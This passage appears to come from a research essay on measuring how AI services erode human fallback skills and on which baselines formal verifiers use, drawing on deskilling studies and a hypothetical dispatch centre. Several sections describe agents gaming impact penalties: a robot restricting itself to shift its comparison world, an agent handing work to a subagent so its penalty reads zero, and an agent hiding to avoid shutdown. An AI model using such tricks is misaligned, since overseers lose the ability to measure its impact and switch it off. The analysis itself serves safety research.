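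A rollout at the time of signing would show the closure's effect. Five years without the school would leave the staff at 59.0 even if the AI never took a call, so the loss would be 41.0 and the contract would fail a limit of 25. But the supplier might have planned to pay for the school to reopen after one year, which would have kept the loss near 10. That contract would also fail if the rollout left out the supplier's plans. And if the centre closed its school before anyone required verification, the continuing decline never counts against the service under the stepwise baseline, so the supplier has no reason to help reopen the school.

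### Measuring output instead of fallback capacity

The yearly losses assume that the specification compares fallback capacity. Comparing current output instead gives very different results. After five years, the centre handles 120 calls an hour with the AI, but would handle 32.8 if the AI were switched off.

If the measure counts only losses, the loss from continuing is zero, because the service handles 120 calls and the staff would handle 32.8. The loss is also zero in every other year, since the service always handles more calls than the staff. The verifier would approve continued service indefinitely, and the margin would grow as the staff lost skill.

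With a measure that counts any difference, continuing scores 87.2, which exceeds a limit of 25. Switching off scores zero because it is the baseline. The verifier would therefore rank switching off above continuing, even though it leaves callers with barely a quarter of the service they had. The first year would have passed under the same measure because the difference was only 20. The score for continuing rises as switching off becomes more harmful.

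*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty for negative effects only, because the aim is to discourage harm. Lindner and colleagues give an example of the problem with counting improvements as deviations. An AI running a chemical plant should use a free way to capture carbon dioxide if it finds one, but a penalty on every change would discourage it from doing so.

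Turner and colleagues count both gains and losses in an agent's ability to achieve its goals, because a measure that counts only losses adds no penalty for avoiding shutdown. An agent that expects its designers to switch it off can hide in the factory, which leaves it more able to achieve its goals than if it had been switched off.

The best approach to dependency is probably to combine a measure that counts only losses in fallback capacity with a separate condition on shutdown. The measure would not penalise a service for coaching the staff from 100 calls an hour to 110. The condition would require that the centre can always switch the system off, whatever happens to the number of calls.

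### When stopping is the dangerous action

The switch-off problem is one example of a wider difficulty with using inaction as a baseline. A cleaning robot can stop at any time, but doing nothing is often unsafe for a system in continuous control, such as one driving a car. Lindner and colleagues consider this a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, because it compares the action at every step with a world in which nobody is driving.

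If the comparison world is disastrous, an agent can cause other harms without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest following the road as a better default, but acknowledge that such defaults are hard to define without knowing the task.

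A dispatch service becomes more like the car as the staff lose skill. On the first day, the centre can switch the AI off and return to 100 calls an hour. After five years, switching it off is itself an emergency. If a faulty update then cuts the AI's output from 120 calls an hour to 60, the service still handles 27.2 more calls an hour than it would if the centre stopped using the AI now, so a loss-only measure of output would show no loss. Before the centre became dependent, the same fault would have meant handling 40 fewer calls an hour than stopping.

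A safer comparison would be with a planned handover, in which staff retrain while the AI gradually takes fewer calls. This would better show whether the centre should stop, but it assumes the supplier will cooperate, which a bankrupt supplier can't do.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) uses the stepwise baseline in a mathematical proof. A corrigible agent is one that stays open to correction and shutdown. Nayebi's agent has five objectives, weighted to put the safety objectives ahead of ordinary usefulness. One objective is to keep the off switch working, and another is to limit the agent's impact compared with doing nothing at the current step.

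Nayebi shows that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An agent may accept shutdown and still do more harm than good, so his proof that people benefit on average needs two more assumptions. He assumes that the overseer switches the agent off whenever its action seems worse than shutdown ("vigilance"), and that immediate shutdown has an expected value of at least zero ("caution").

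Dependency weakens both assumptions. If zero represents the 100 calls an hour that the staff could once handle, shutdown after five years is worth −67.2, so caution fails and the theorem no longer applies. If zero represents the 32.8 they can handle now, caution holds, but the theorem guarantees only that callers will do no worse on average than with an unprepared centre. Vigilance can still hold in that case, but it offers less protection, because a vigilant overseer would leave the faulty service running at 60 calls an hour rather than shut it down and fall to 32.8.

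### Changing the comparison world

Stuart Armstrong has raised two objections to the stepwise baseline, both about an agent that lowers its penalty by changing the comparison.

One problem is that the agent's preferences can be inconsistent over time. Armstrong imagines a robot that is rewarded for reaching a blue button. It is penalized whenever a move changes how easily it could reach a red button to the south, though pressing the red button is not its goal. The robot starts seven squares from the red button, and the direct route to the blue button passes within three squares of the red one. But the robot can first bar itself from moving south for more than 30 turns, without losing any time. It then can't reach the red button during that period whatever it does, so it can take the direct route without further penalty.

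Suppose each step of delay multiplies a button's value by 0.9. The direct route incurs total penalties of about 0.50 times the red button's value, while a 31-turn ban incurs a single penalty of about 0.45 times that value. At 0.99 per step, the ban would incur a larger penalty than the direct route, so the trick doesn't always reduce the total penalty. When it does, the robot gives up moves it never intended to make, purely to change the world it is compared with.

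The objection also applies to other baselines. Armstrong shows that a similar trick works when the comparison is with the starting state or with inaction from the start. One reply is that the inconsistency arises only because the ban lies outside the formal model. If the model records whether the robot has restricted itself, the robot's preferences become consistent. But its penalty then depends on that restriction, which a designer wouldn't want.

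A dispatch supplier could do something similar. After seven years of service, the staff can handle 21.0 calls an hour without AI. If the supplier persuades the centre to scrap the consoles they would use for this, fallback capacity drops to zero. That counts as a single loss of 21.0, within the limit of 25, and no loss is counted in later years. Nobody notices the missing consoles while the service runs, because they are needed only if it stops.

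Armstrong's other objection concerns subagents, separate systems that an agent builds to act for it. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he points out that once an agent has built one, it can do nothing at every later step. If chance plays no part in what happens next, the actual world and the comparison world are identical, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

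At the dispatch centre, the certified system might set up a second program after one year and leave it to answer the calls. The certified system then does nothing, so its stepwise cost is zero every year while the staff's capacity falls from 80 calls an hour to 32.8. Moving customers to a new product under a separate contract would have the same effect on the certificate, even without bad intent.

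A reply in the discussion of Armstrong's post is that inaction rollouts detect this when the subagent is created, because the subagent continues to act in one projection and doesn't exist in the other. At the dispatch centre, a four-year rollout would show a loss of 47.2, well over the limit, but a one-year rollout would show only 16. The projection also has to end with both programs withdrawn, since otherwise the second one would keep handling calls and hide the staff's loss.

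Armstrong answers that a single penalty may still be small. After creating the subagent, the agent incurs no more penalties, and a capable subagent could control the measured quantities closely enough to keep the initial penalty low. Designers must keep the penalty low enough to allow some useful work, and building a subagent might then incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the job. The reply concedes that an agent may gain from the switch. On a winding road, rollouts can penalise every turn of the wheel, because each turn prevents a crash. An agent that has handed the wheel to a subagent avoids those repeated penalties.

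Armstrong also finds that subagents make no difference when the comparison is with inaction from the start and the measure doesn't depend on what the agent itself can do. Fallback capacity meets the second condition because it measures what the staff can do. Under the inaction baseline, the loss after five years is therefore 67.2 whichever program has been answering the calls.

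## What experiments and real withdrawals measure

The dispatch centre's 20% yearly loss of capacity is invented, and real figures have to come from studies of people who used AI and then worked without it. Each study compares their unaided work with something else, which serves as the baseline even if the researchers never call it one.

| Study design | What researchers compare | Nearest baseline |
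|---|---|---|
| Control group without AI | People who lost AI and people who worked alone throughout | Inaction |
| Before and after | Unaided work before AI arrived and unaided work later | The starting state |
| Sudden outage | Output just before and just after the service stops | Stepwise |
| Control group with a different AI | People who lost one system and people who lost another | Competitor |

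The match is only approximate. For example, a control group avoids AI for the length of the study, but by 2026 many of its members have probably used a chatbot for years. The result doesn't count any skill they lost before the study began.

### Removing the assistant without warning

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost access to it for the last three. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The control group worked alone throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on correct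 answers.

On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group solved 74%. In the formula for dependency cost, *B* is 74 and *W* is 57, which gives 17 problems per 100 at the moment of withdrawal.

That figure is probably too high. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group who were weak at maths could meet the second requirement by copying the AI's answers, but people in the control group could not, so the researchers excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. Selection alone could explain the whole gap. If everyone they excluded would have solved none of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%, though that is an extreme assumption.

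The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this. Liu and colleagues gave everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and used those results to decide whom to exclude. They excluded similar shares of both groups, 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it at the same point, in case the change of screen was distracting.

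The gap shrank to 6 points, 71% against 77%. Under the same extreme assumption about excluded people, the rates would be about 63% and 67%, so this time a gap remains. There was also a gap among people who had solved all three early problems, 78% against 85%.

The third experiment replaced fractions with reading comprehension. Its 201 participants answered five questions with or without AI and then three alone. The AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%.

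### Giving up and getting it wrong

Liu and colleagues also recorded how often people skipped the final problems.

| Experiment | Solved after AI use | Solved by control group | Skipped after AI use | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fractions) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so extra skipping accounts for about half the gap in each experiment. However, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance in the second experiment. Some people who skipped would have answered wrongly anyway.

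A verifier would need to know whether people have lost skill or persistence. A dispatcher can't skip an emergency call, so a loss of persistence among participants paid a flat fee may not occur in a control room. Willingness to try may also return faster than skill, so recovery would be shorter if the loss is mainly one of persistence.

How people used the assistant seems to matter too. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, nearly the same as the control group. This suggests that a service could preserve fallback capacity by offering hints, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may have other causes.

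The 37 people who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89% of the problems, 12 points more than the control group. If the groups differed only in their use of AI, these people should have performed like the control group. The groups showed no significant difference on the early problems, but three easy fractions are a weak test of ability or motivation. Part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints may therefore reflect differences in the people themselves.

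Sessions in all three experiments took only about 10 to 15 minutes, and participants faced the final problems immediately after losing the AI. The results therefore estimate the loss at that moment, *C*(0), and don't show whether it would last until the next day. We also can't multiply a 6-point loss by the number of sessions in a year. Liu and colleagues say that longer studies must show whether the effect builds up or fades with daily use.

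### Losing a skill and never learning it

School pupils are still learning the skill that AI might erode, so a shortfall can mean that they learned less rather than forgot anything. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 as an aid to maths practice among nearly a thousand high school students in three grades. GPT Base was unrestricted, and GPT Tutor had safeguards meant to protect learning.

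According to the summary of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students who had used GPT Base performed 17% worse after losing access than students who had never had it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this.

The control group makes this close to an inaction baseline. Comparing students with their starting state could have given the opposite impression. Suppose students begin a course with a score of 40, and those without AI finish on 60. A 17% shortfall puts the GPT Base group on about 50, which is 10 points above their starting score but 10 points below what they would have scored without AI. A dispatch centre that compared its recruits only with their first day would miss the same kind of loss.

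The study also comes closest to using a competitor baseline, because it includes two AI systems. With the same student results, GPT Base caused nearly all of the 17% shortfall if the alternative was GPT Tutor, but no additional shortfall if the alternative was a rival's equally unrestricted chatbot.

For adults who already know how to do the task, comparing their final score with their earlier score may give a similar answer to comparing it with a control group's. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final test than on the early one, and 12 points lower than the control group. The two results are close because the control group's score barely changed. But the final test included harder problems, so the control group may have improved somewhat.

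### A study that found no reliable loss

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with the board game Othello, where the player with more discs at the end wins. The researchers asked 111 people to finish one game with help from GPT-5.5, which had access to the best move, and then two similar games alone. Another 100 people, recruited through the same channels, played all three games without AI.

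The group with the assistant averaged 27.3 of the 64 discs, and the group without it averaged 21.5. When both groups played alone, those who had used AI averaged 0.25 more discs per game. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more, so the difference could be due to chance.

A loss of 0.58 discs would be about a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly the size of the loss in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The Othello result therefore makes a much larger loss unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

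Li and colleagues' set-up may have reduced the harm. They selected people who could write a good prompt, required them to send the assistant at least five messages, and told the assistant to act as a coach, although it would still give the answer if asked. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants could copy answers without any discussion.

The Othello study also shows why good results with AI are a poor guide to fallback capacity. Among the 97 people who played every game to the end, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse alone (correlation −0.31). People who often asked for the next move did better with AI and worse without it. One participant sent five short messages, all asking where to play, won the assisted game with 33 discs, and then averaged 24 alone. Another asked about general principles, lost the assisted game with 19 discs, and then averaged 36 alone, a score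 no participant beat. That participant still described the assistant as unhelpful.

Participants who explained their own thinking in more of their messages did better alone. Those who did so in at least 40% of their messages held 1.78 more discs per game than the group without AI. Li and colleagues don't claim that explaining caused the improvement, since people who already study the board closely may also talk about it more. They tested part of the mechanism by rewriting participants' messages and resending them to the assistant. Messages that asked directly for a move got more direct answers, but this doesn't show what participants would have learned from the rewritten conversations.

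Asking staff whether they could manage without AI may not help much either. After playing without AI, the group that had used it earlier rated its own success at 2.95 on a seven-point scale, against 2.51 for the other group, although the two had played about equally well.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence from professional work concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with examinations done without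 AI in the three months after.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

This was only a partial withdrawal, because AI remained in use on other days. After AI was introduced, 47% of the examinations analysed were still done without it. If AI did cause the fall, working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent it, which casts doubt on the dispatch centre's plan to preserve skill with one unaided day a week.

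But the baseline is the starting state, so the 6-point fall includes the effects of everything else that changed that winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

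Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and fewer of them were women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found an association with AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She adds that the study does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find.

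If the detection rate would have fallen by just 1.6 points without AI, the confidence interval for AI's effect would reach zero. Data from similar centres that never adopted AI could help settle this by showing directly how the rate changed without it.

The choice of output also affects whether a loss is detected. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost identical in the two periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, so a specification based only on those would show no loss.

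### The same doctors after AI removal

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. They found no significant change in that share from before AI was introduced to after it was removed, either for experienced doctors or for the seven who had performed 1,000 colonoscopies or fewer.

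In the Norwegian study, the odds for all doctors together of finding such a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.95 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.11). In the Polish study, by Budzyń and colleagues, the adjusted figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian data make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a modest loss would fit both studies. The studies also used different AI products and counted different growths.

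The less experienced Norwegian doctors show how much the comparison matters. They found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after removal, which looks like lasting improvement. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and most of the others had found more polyps from the start. If each doctor's rate in every phase counts in proportion to the examinations he or she did in the last phase, the rates become 35.8%, 43.1% and 36.3%. From these figures one could draw three conclusions:

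- Compared with the starting state, the doctors gained about half a percentage point.
- Compared with continuing the service, they lost nearly 7 points when it ended.
- Compared with never having had AI, the effect is unknown, because the trial had no such group.

The missing group matters most for doctors who are still learning. The last phase came about 17 months after the first on average. If ordinary practice would have brought these doctors to 40% in that time, using AI left them nearly 4 percentage points below where they would have been. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time, which is evidence against a large hidden loss. But every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of time is hard to separate from the effect of AI.

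### Counting dependency in conversations

Companies that run AI services have much more data, in the form of their users' conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used an AI model to rate each conversation for "reliance and dependency". The lowest rating describes someone who functions normally without AI. The highest describes someone who can't function without it, such as a user who writes that they can't get through the day.

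More than one conversation in 10,000 received the highest rating. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would be more than 10,000 a day.

This measures a level of apparent dependency without a counterfactual, because each rating comes from a single conversation and nobody observes the same person without AI. Someone who could barely cope before using Claude might get the highest rating, even though Claude didn't make them less able to cope. The dispatchers would probably get the lowest, even after losing two thirds of their capacity, because they have no reason to mention the loss while the service runs.

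The method would also miss many cases of lost professional skill. Sharma and colleagues mainly studied whether AI distorts people's beliefs, values and actions, and before rating the conversations they filtered out those with little relevance to that subject, including purely technical use. A programmer who could no longer write code alone might therefore never be counted. They say that losing a skill need not involve such distortion, and give the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting satellite navigation.

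Repeating the count later wouldn't provide the missing comparison. Sharma and colleagues also found that worrying patterns became more common from late 2024 to late 2025 in conversations on which users had submitted feedback, but they note that the kind of people who submit feedback may have changed. A rise could mean that individuals became more dependent, or that people who were already dependent started using the service more.

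### Outages and the withdrawals of 2026

A real outage avoids some of these problems because people have to work without the service and face real consequences. But output falls both because the service's benefit ends and because people have lost skill. At the dispatch centre, an outage after five years would show only the total fall of 87.2 calls an hour. Separating the two effects requires knowing that the staff could once handle 100 calls an hour.

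One outage also can't show how much more skill people would lose by using the service for another year. To measure that, researchers would need to run two drills without the service, a year apart. If skill also fades for other reasons, they would need a comparison group that paused the service.

Organisations sometimes stop using AI without taking these measurements. Zhou reports that her endoscopy unit at Stanford tried an AI detection system for three months and then stopped using it. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the system and 41.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. She gives no detection rate for the period after the trial, so we can't tell from her account whether the doctors' unaided performance had changed.

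Three events of 2026 raise the same question on a larger scale: the suspension of the AI model Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's plan to end the coding tool Cursor's access to its models, and OpenAI's pause in September. None of the studies above measured how these events affected people's unaided work or recorded what users switched to, so they don't show how much fallback capacity was lost, if any.

Figures on switching would measure dependency on one supplier, not on AI in general. If people who used Claude Fable 5 moved to another model and kept up their output, the figures would not show what they could do without AI. The same applies to Cursor's users if the tool continues to offer models from other companies. OpenAI's pause counts as a withdrawal only for people who were relying on the systems it paused.

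A planned cutoff such as Cursor's is the easiest of the three to study. Before access ends, researchers could ask programmers to complete a set of tasks without any AI, and ask a similar group who had never relied on AI to do the same. The difference would estimate the dependency cost under the inaction baseline, provided the groups were otherwise alike. Repeating the tasks some months later with programmers who had stopped using AI altogether would show how quickly the skill returns.

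## What each baseline requires of the world model and the proof

Researchers studying a planned cutoff can compare programmers who relied on AI with programmers who did not. A verifier that approves a service before anyone uses it has no users to compare, so the world model has to supply both sides of the comparison. This changes the kind of statement the verifier has to prove.

### Two runs instead of one

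Most safety requirements concern one run of a system at a time. If the requirement is that the dispatch centre never handles fewer than 75 calls an hour, a single run in which it drops to 70 disproves it. But no single run can disprove the claim that the service never reduces the centre's rate by more than 25 calls an hour, because a centre that handles 70 with the service might have handled 100 in the comparison world, or only 60.

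Computer scientists call a requirement that relates several runs a hyperproperty. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, traces the term to 2008, but some hyperproperties are older. Noninterference, a security requirement from 1982, holds if an ordinary user sees exactly what they would have seen if a user with secret access had done nothing. This requirement compares a run with one in which the second user is inactive. A dependency limit is looser because it allows the two runs to differ by up to a set amount.

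Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to include hyperproperties and causal counterfactual queries, and note that reward functions typically can't express either. Written as a hyperproperty, the limit for the dispatch centre would compare every run with the service to every run without it that has the same external shocks. From withdrawal until the horizon, output without the service could exceed output with it by at most *L*.

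The check needs little computation because the requirement covers every pair of runs. For finite models without probabilities, Finkbeiner reports that checking such a requirement takes very little memory relative to the size of the model. Each switch between "every" and "some" in a requirement can make the check exponentially harder.

When the world model includes probabilities, the amount of computation the proof needs depends on what the specification compares. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) covers Markov decision processes, models in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. An algorithm can often compare the probabilities of two events efficiently, because it can calculate each one separately on the original model. For one class of these comparisons, *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability (Extended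 Version)* (2025) presents a method that scales orders of magnitude better than earlier tools on several benchmarks.

No algorithm can check probabilistic hyperproperties in every case. Checking some of them requires self-composition, which runs two copies of the model side by side as one larger model, so a model with a million states can become one with a trillion.

Comparing only the probabilities can miss harm. Suppose the centre would be overwhelmed on 10% of days after withdrawal, and on 10% of days if it had never used AI. The comparison shows no loss, but if the bad days never coincide, the deployment has made callers worse off on 10% of days and better off on a different 10%. Only a check on pairs of runs can distinguish this from a case where the bad days are the same.

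### One set of ranges and two verdicts

Suppose the world model estimates that, after five years, the dispatch centre's staff would handle between 85 and 115 calls an hour without deployment, and between 20 and 45 after withdrawal. The service would fail the usual limit of 25 however values from the two ranges are paired, so this example uses a looser limit of 75.

A verifier that chooses the worst case separately in each world bounds the cost at 115 − 20 = 95, and the service fails.

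But the ranges may come from a single external shock, such as a flu epidemic that keeps dispatchers at home in both worlds. In a severe winter, the centre would handle 85 calls without deployment and 20 after withdrawal, which is 65 fewer. In a mild winter, it would handle 115 and 45, which is 70 fewer. If both outputs change linearly between these extremes, the shortfall never exceeds 70 and the service passes. The figure of 95 compares a mild winter without deployment to a severe winter after withdrawal.

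If the outputs change unevenly, the verifier has to check every severity of winter, not only the extremes. In a moderate winter, a centre that never used AI might call in reserve dispatchers and still handle 110 calls, while the centre that lost its AI handles 25. The difference is then 85 calls, and the service fails after all.

A shared shock doesn't always lower the bound. Suppose the shock is the centre's budget. Without AI, a generous budget pays for more dispatchers, and output is 115. With AI, the same money pays for more automation, which leaves dispatchers less practice at working unaided, so output after withdrawal is 20. With a tight budget, the corresponding outputs are 85 and 45. The shortfall can therefore reach 95, the difference between 115 and 20 under the generous budget.

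### What justifies pairing the shocks

Pairing requires that the shock have a cause that deployment does not affect, and that the modeller know how each world responds to the shock. In the causal models that Richens and colleagues use, anything the action cannot influence has the same value in both worlds. Flu and weather probably qualify, but staff turnover does not, because an AI service may change who stays.

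Outcome data can't establish the pairing, because nobody can observe the same case both with and without the service. The same is true of the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compared. A simulator can rerun the same random events with and without the service, but the result shows only the pairing that its programmers built in.

Researchers could gather indirect evidence by following neighbouring centres, some with AI and some without, and running regular drills without AI through the same winters. If the centres' unaided output rises and falls together, pairing the flu shock becomes more credible.

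Without such evidence, the separate worst case is the safer choice, because it can't understate the loss as long as the ranges are right. Richens and colleagues similarly recommend using an upper bound on harm when the causal model is unknown. The doctors at the Southside clinic, who stopped practising unaided, would miss 40 diagnoses in 100 after withdrawal, against 15 if they had kept their old skill. The average loss is 25 diagnoses per 100, but the number of patients missed only because of the deployment could be anywhere from 25 to 40. It is 25 if the 15 patients the doctors would have missed anyway are among the 40, and 40 if none of them are. Whether the clinic meets a limit of 30 such patients therefore depends on how much the two groups overlap.

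### Reconstructing the other world from events

At a review after five years, the verifier also has a record of what happened, so it can answer a counterfactual query. To do so, it infers from the record which shocks must have occurred, changes the policy to one without the service, and reruns the model with those shocks.

Many causal models can fit the same record and give different counterfactual answers. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) give a three-state example in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. After observing one transition, they ask how likely a different transition would have been from another starting state. The ordinary probability of that second transition is 0.4, but without further assumptions its counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1. A popular ready-made causal model gives 0.35, while adding two assumptions narrows the answer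 to exactly 0.4. Loose bounds get looser over many steps, so a five-year reconstruction without such assumptions may be almost uninformative.

One of the two assumptions is that observing an outcome in one world can't make the same outcome less likely in the other. This suits the flu example, where low output in one world suggests low output in the other. It fails in the budget example, where low output after withdrawal suggests a generous budget, and therefore high output without AI. A verifier that made the assumption there would get narrow bounds that could be wrong.

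*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the method to models whose probabilities come from limited data. If the two assumptions hold and the model's ranges contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the counterfactual ranges contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence.

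In one experiment, they bounded the score that a better policy would have earned in a small grid world, where the correct average was 333:

| Source of the model's probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated paths | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 simulated paths | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 simulated paths | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data narrows the bounds, but even exact probabilities leave a gap of 138. Part of the gap remains because different causal models fit those probabilities. Part may come from the method. It bounds each transition separately, so it can combine probabilities that no single causal model would produce, much as the bound of 95 combines two different winters.

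Choosing one causal model to avoid the gap is also risky. In a simulated frozen lake, Lally and colleagues compared policies by their average score under the least favourable causal model. Policies based on the ready-made model scored −4.8, and those based on the bounds 34.6.

The stepwise baseline avoids much of this difficulty because its comparison world has the same past as the actual one. Nobody has to infer what the shocks of the last five years would have done in a world with a different history, and only future shocks need to be paired between the two worlds.

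### How far each baseline has to project

At the dispatch centre, the inaction baseline requires the world model to reconstruct five years of recruitment, training, pay and retirement without AI, which nobody observed. The competitor baseline requires a similar history that includes rival firms. The centre's records contain little of either history. A stepwise comparison starts from the staff's present capacity and projects a one-year pause.

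*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a similar trade-off in a simulated environment for testing side effects. Comparing with the starting state needs no computation but counts every natural change as a side effect, while comparing with inaction needs a full simulation.

Suppose the centre's managers are deciding whether to run the service for a fifth year. The table shows how far each comparison world extends and the loss measured against it if the service ends after that year. A unit is one call an hour for a year.

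| Baseline | Months projected for the first-day loss | Months projected including seven years of recovery | First-day loss (calls an hour) | Loss over the recovery (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 12 | 96 | 8.2 | 56 |
| Inaction | 60 | 144 | 67.2 | 261 |
| Competitor one year behind, stopped by the same failure | 60 | 144 | 8.2 | 56 |

The stepwise and competitor losses match because a rival one year behind leaves the staff exactly where a one-year pause would.

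The short stepwise check is the easiest to carry out and detects the least accumulated dependency. It needs a projection a fifth as long as the inaction baseline's and detects about an eighth of the first-day loss. By the tenth year, it still needs only a 12-month projection, but it detects a loss of 2.7 calls an hour out of a total of 89.3. The check is easy to carry out, and misses the earlier loss, because both of its worlds start from today's staff.

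Projecting the whole recovery raises the stepwise comparison's requirement from 12 months to 96, two thirds of what the inaction baseline needs. The comparison still detects only 56 of the 261 units, because both worlds include the first four years of skill loss.

### Model error over many steps

Longer projections also weaken the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that a system meets its specification for *n* steps in the model, the probability that it does so in reality is at least

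(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With monthly steps and an ε of 0.5%, the bound is 94% for 12 months, 74% for 60, 62% for 96 and 49% for 144. For the bound to reach 99% over 60 months, the model could be wrong in only about one month in 6,000.

The bound covers one run, but calculating dependency cost requires the model to be right in two runs, one for each world. If errors in the two worlds are independent, the bound for 60 months falls from 74% to 55%. Before deployment, the model has to forecast both worlds. At a review after five years, the centre has observed one of them, so errors about the past matter only in the other.

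ε also has no meaning without a step length. A modeller who switched from months to days and kept ε at 0.5% would lower the five-year bound from 74% to about 0.01%, although the model was no worse. The modeller has to estimate ε again for the shorter step.

These figures are pessimistic because the bound treats every error as if it broke the guarantee. Predicting one retirement too many would seldom change the verdict. If the true limit is 75 calls and the calculated value is 70, the verifier can also tolerate an error of up to 5 calls. The greater difficulty is estimating ε for the comparison world. Forecasters normally measure their error rate by checking predictions against events, which is impossible here because the events predicted for the centre without AI never happened.

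Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One of their replies is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. That reply is weak for dependency, because even an ordinary call-sorting program could erode people's skills without planning anything. Their other replies apply better. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit.

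### Small differences that grow

Even a very accurate model may be unable to predict details. Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, so a small action can lead to a completely different state later. Almost any action then counts as a large effect under both the inaction and stepwise baselines. This makes it harder to find a penalty that permits ordinary work and still prevents serious damage, as Armstrong and Levinstein also warned.

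At the dispatch centre, an ambulance that leaves 30 seconds earlier may then be free for a different emergency. Within weeks, the two simulated worlds have different patients in different ambulances. A verifier that compared them call by call would find thousands of differences, hardly any of them related to dependency.

Fallback capacity avoids most of this because it summarises what the staff can do, regardless of which calls they take. But Lindner and colleagues warn that chaotic differences can also appear in coarse measures. For example, the centre's best trainer might resign after a bad shift in one world and stay for ten years in the other.

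Chaos also limits the pairing of shocks. A severe epidemic or a large budget cut may affect both worlds in recognisably similar ways for years, but the effects of one dispatcher's cold soon diverge between them. If much of the range from 85 to 115 comes from such small events, the verifier can't rely on the paired bound of 70, and the true bound may be close to 95.

### A baseline with many outcomes

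One response is to compare distributions of outcomes instead of single worlds. Wainwright and Eckersley do this in SafeLife, where an agent moves around a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Some levels create new cells at random. At the end of a test, they sample 1,000 successive states from a run without the agent and another 1,000 from the world the agent leaves behind. They compare how often each kind of cell occupies each place. The deviation measures how much has to move, and how far, to turn one pattern into the other.

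Two samples taken without an agent still differ if the environment is random. With 1,000 states, the deviation is roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 states. A verifier for the dispatch centre would also need enough runs to distinguish skill loss from random variation.

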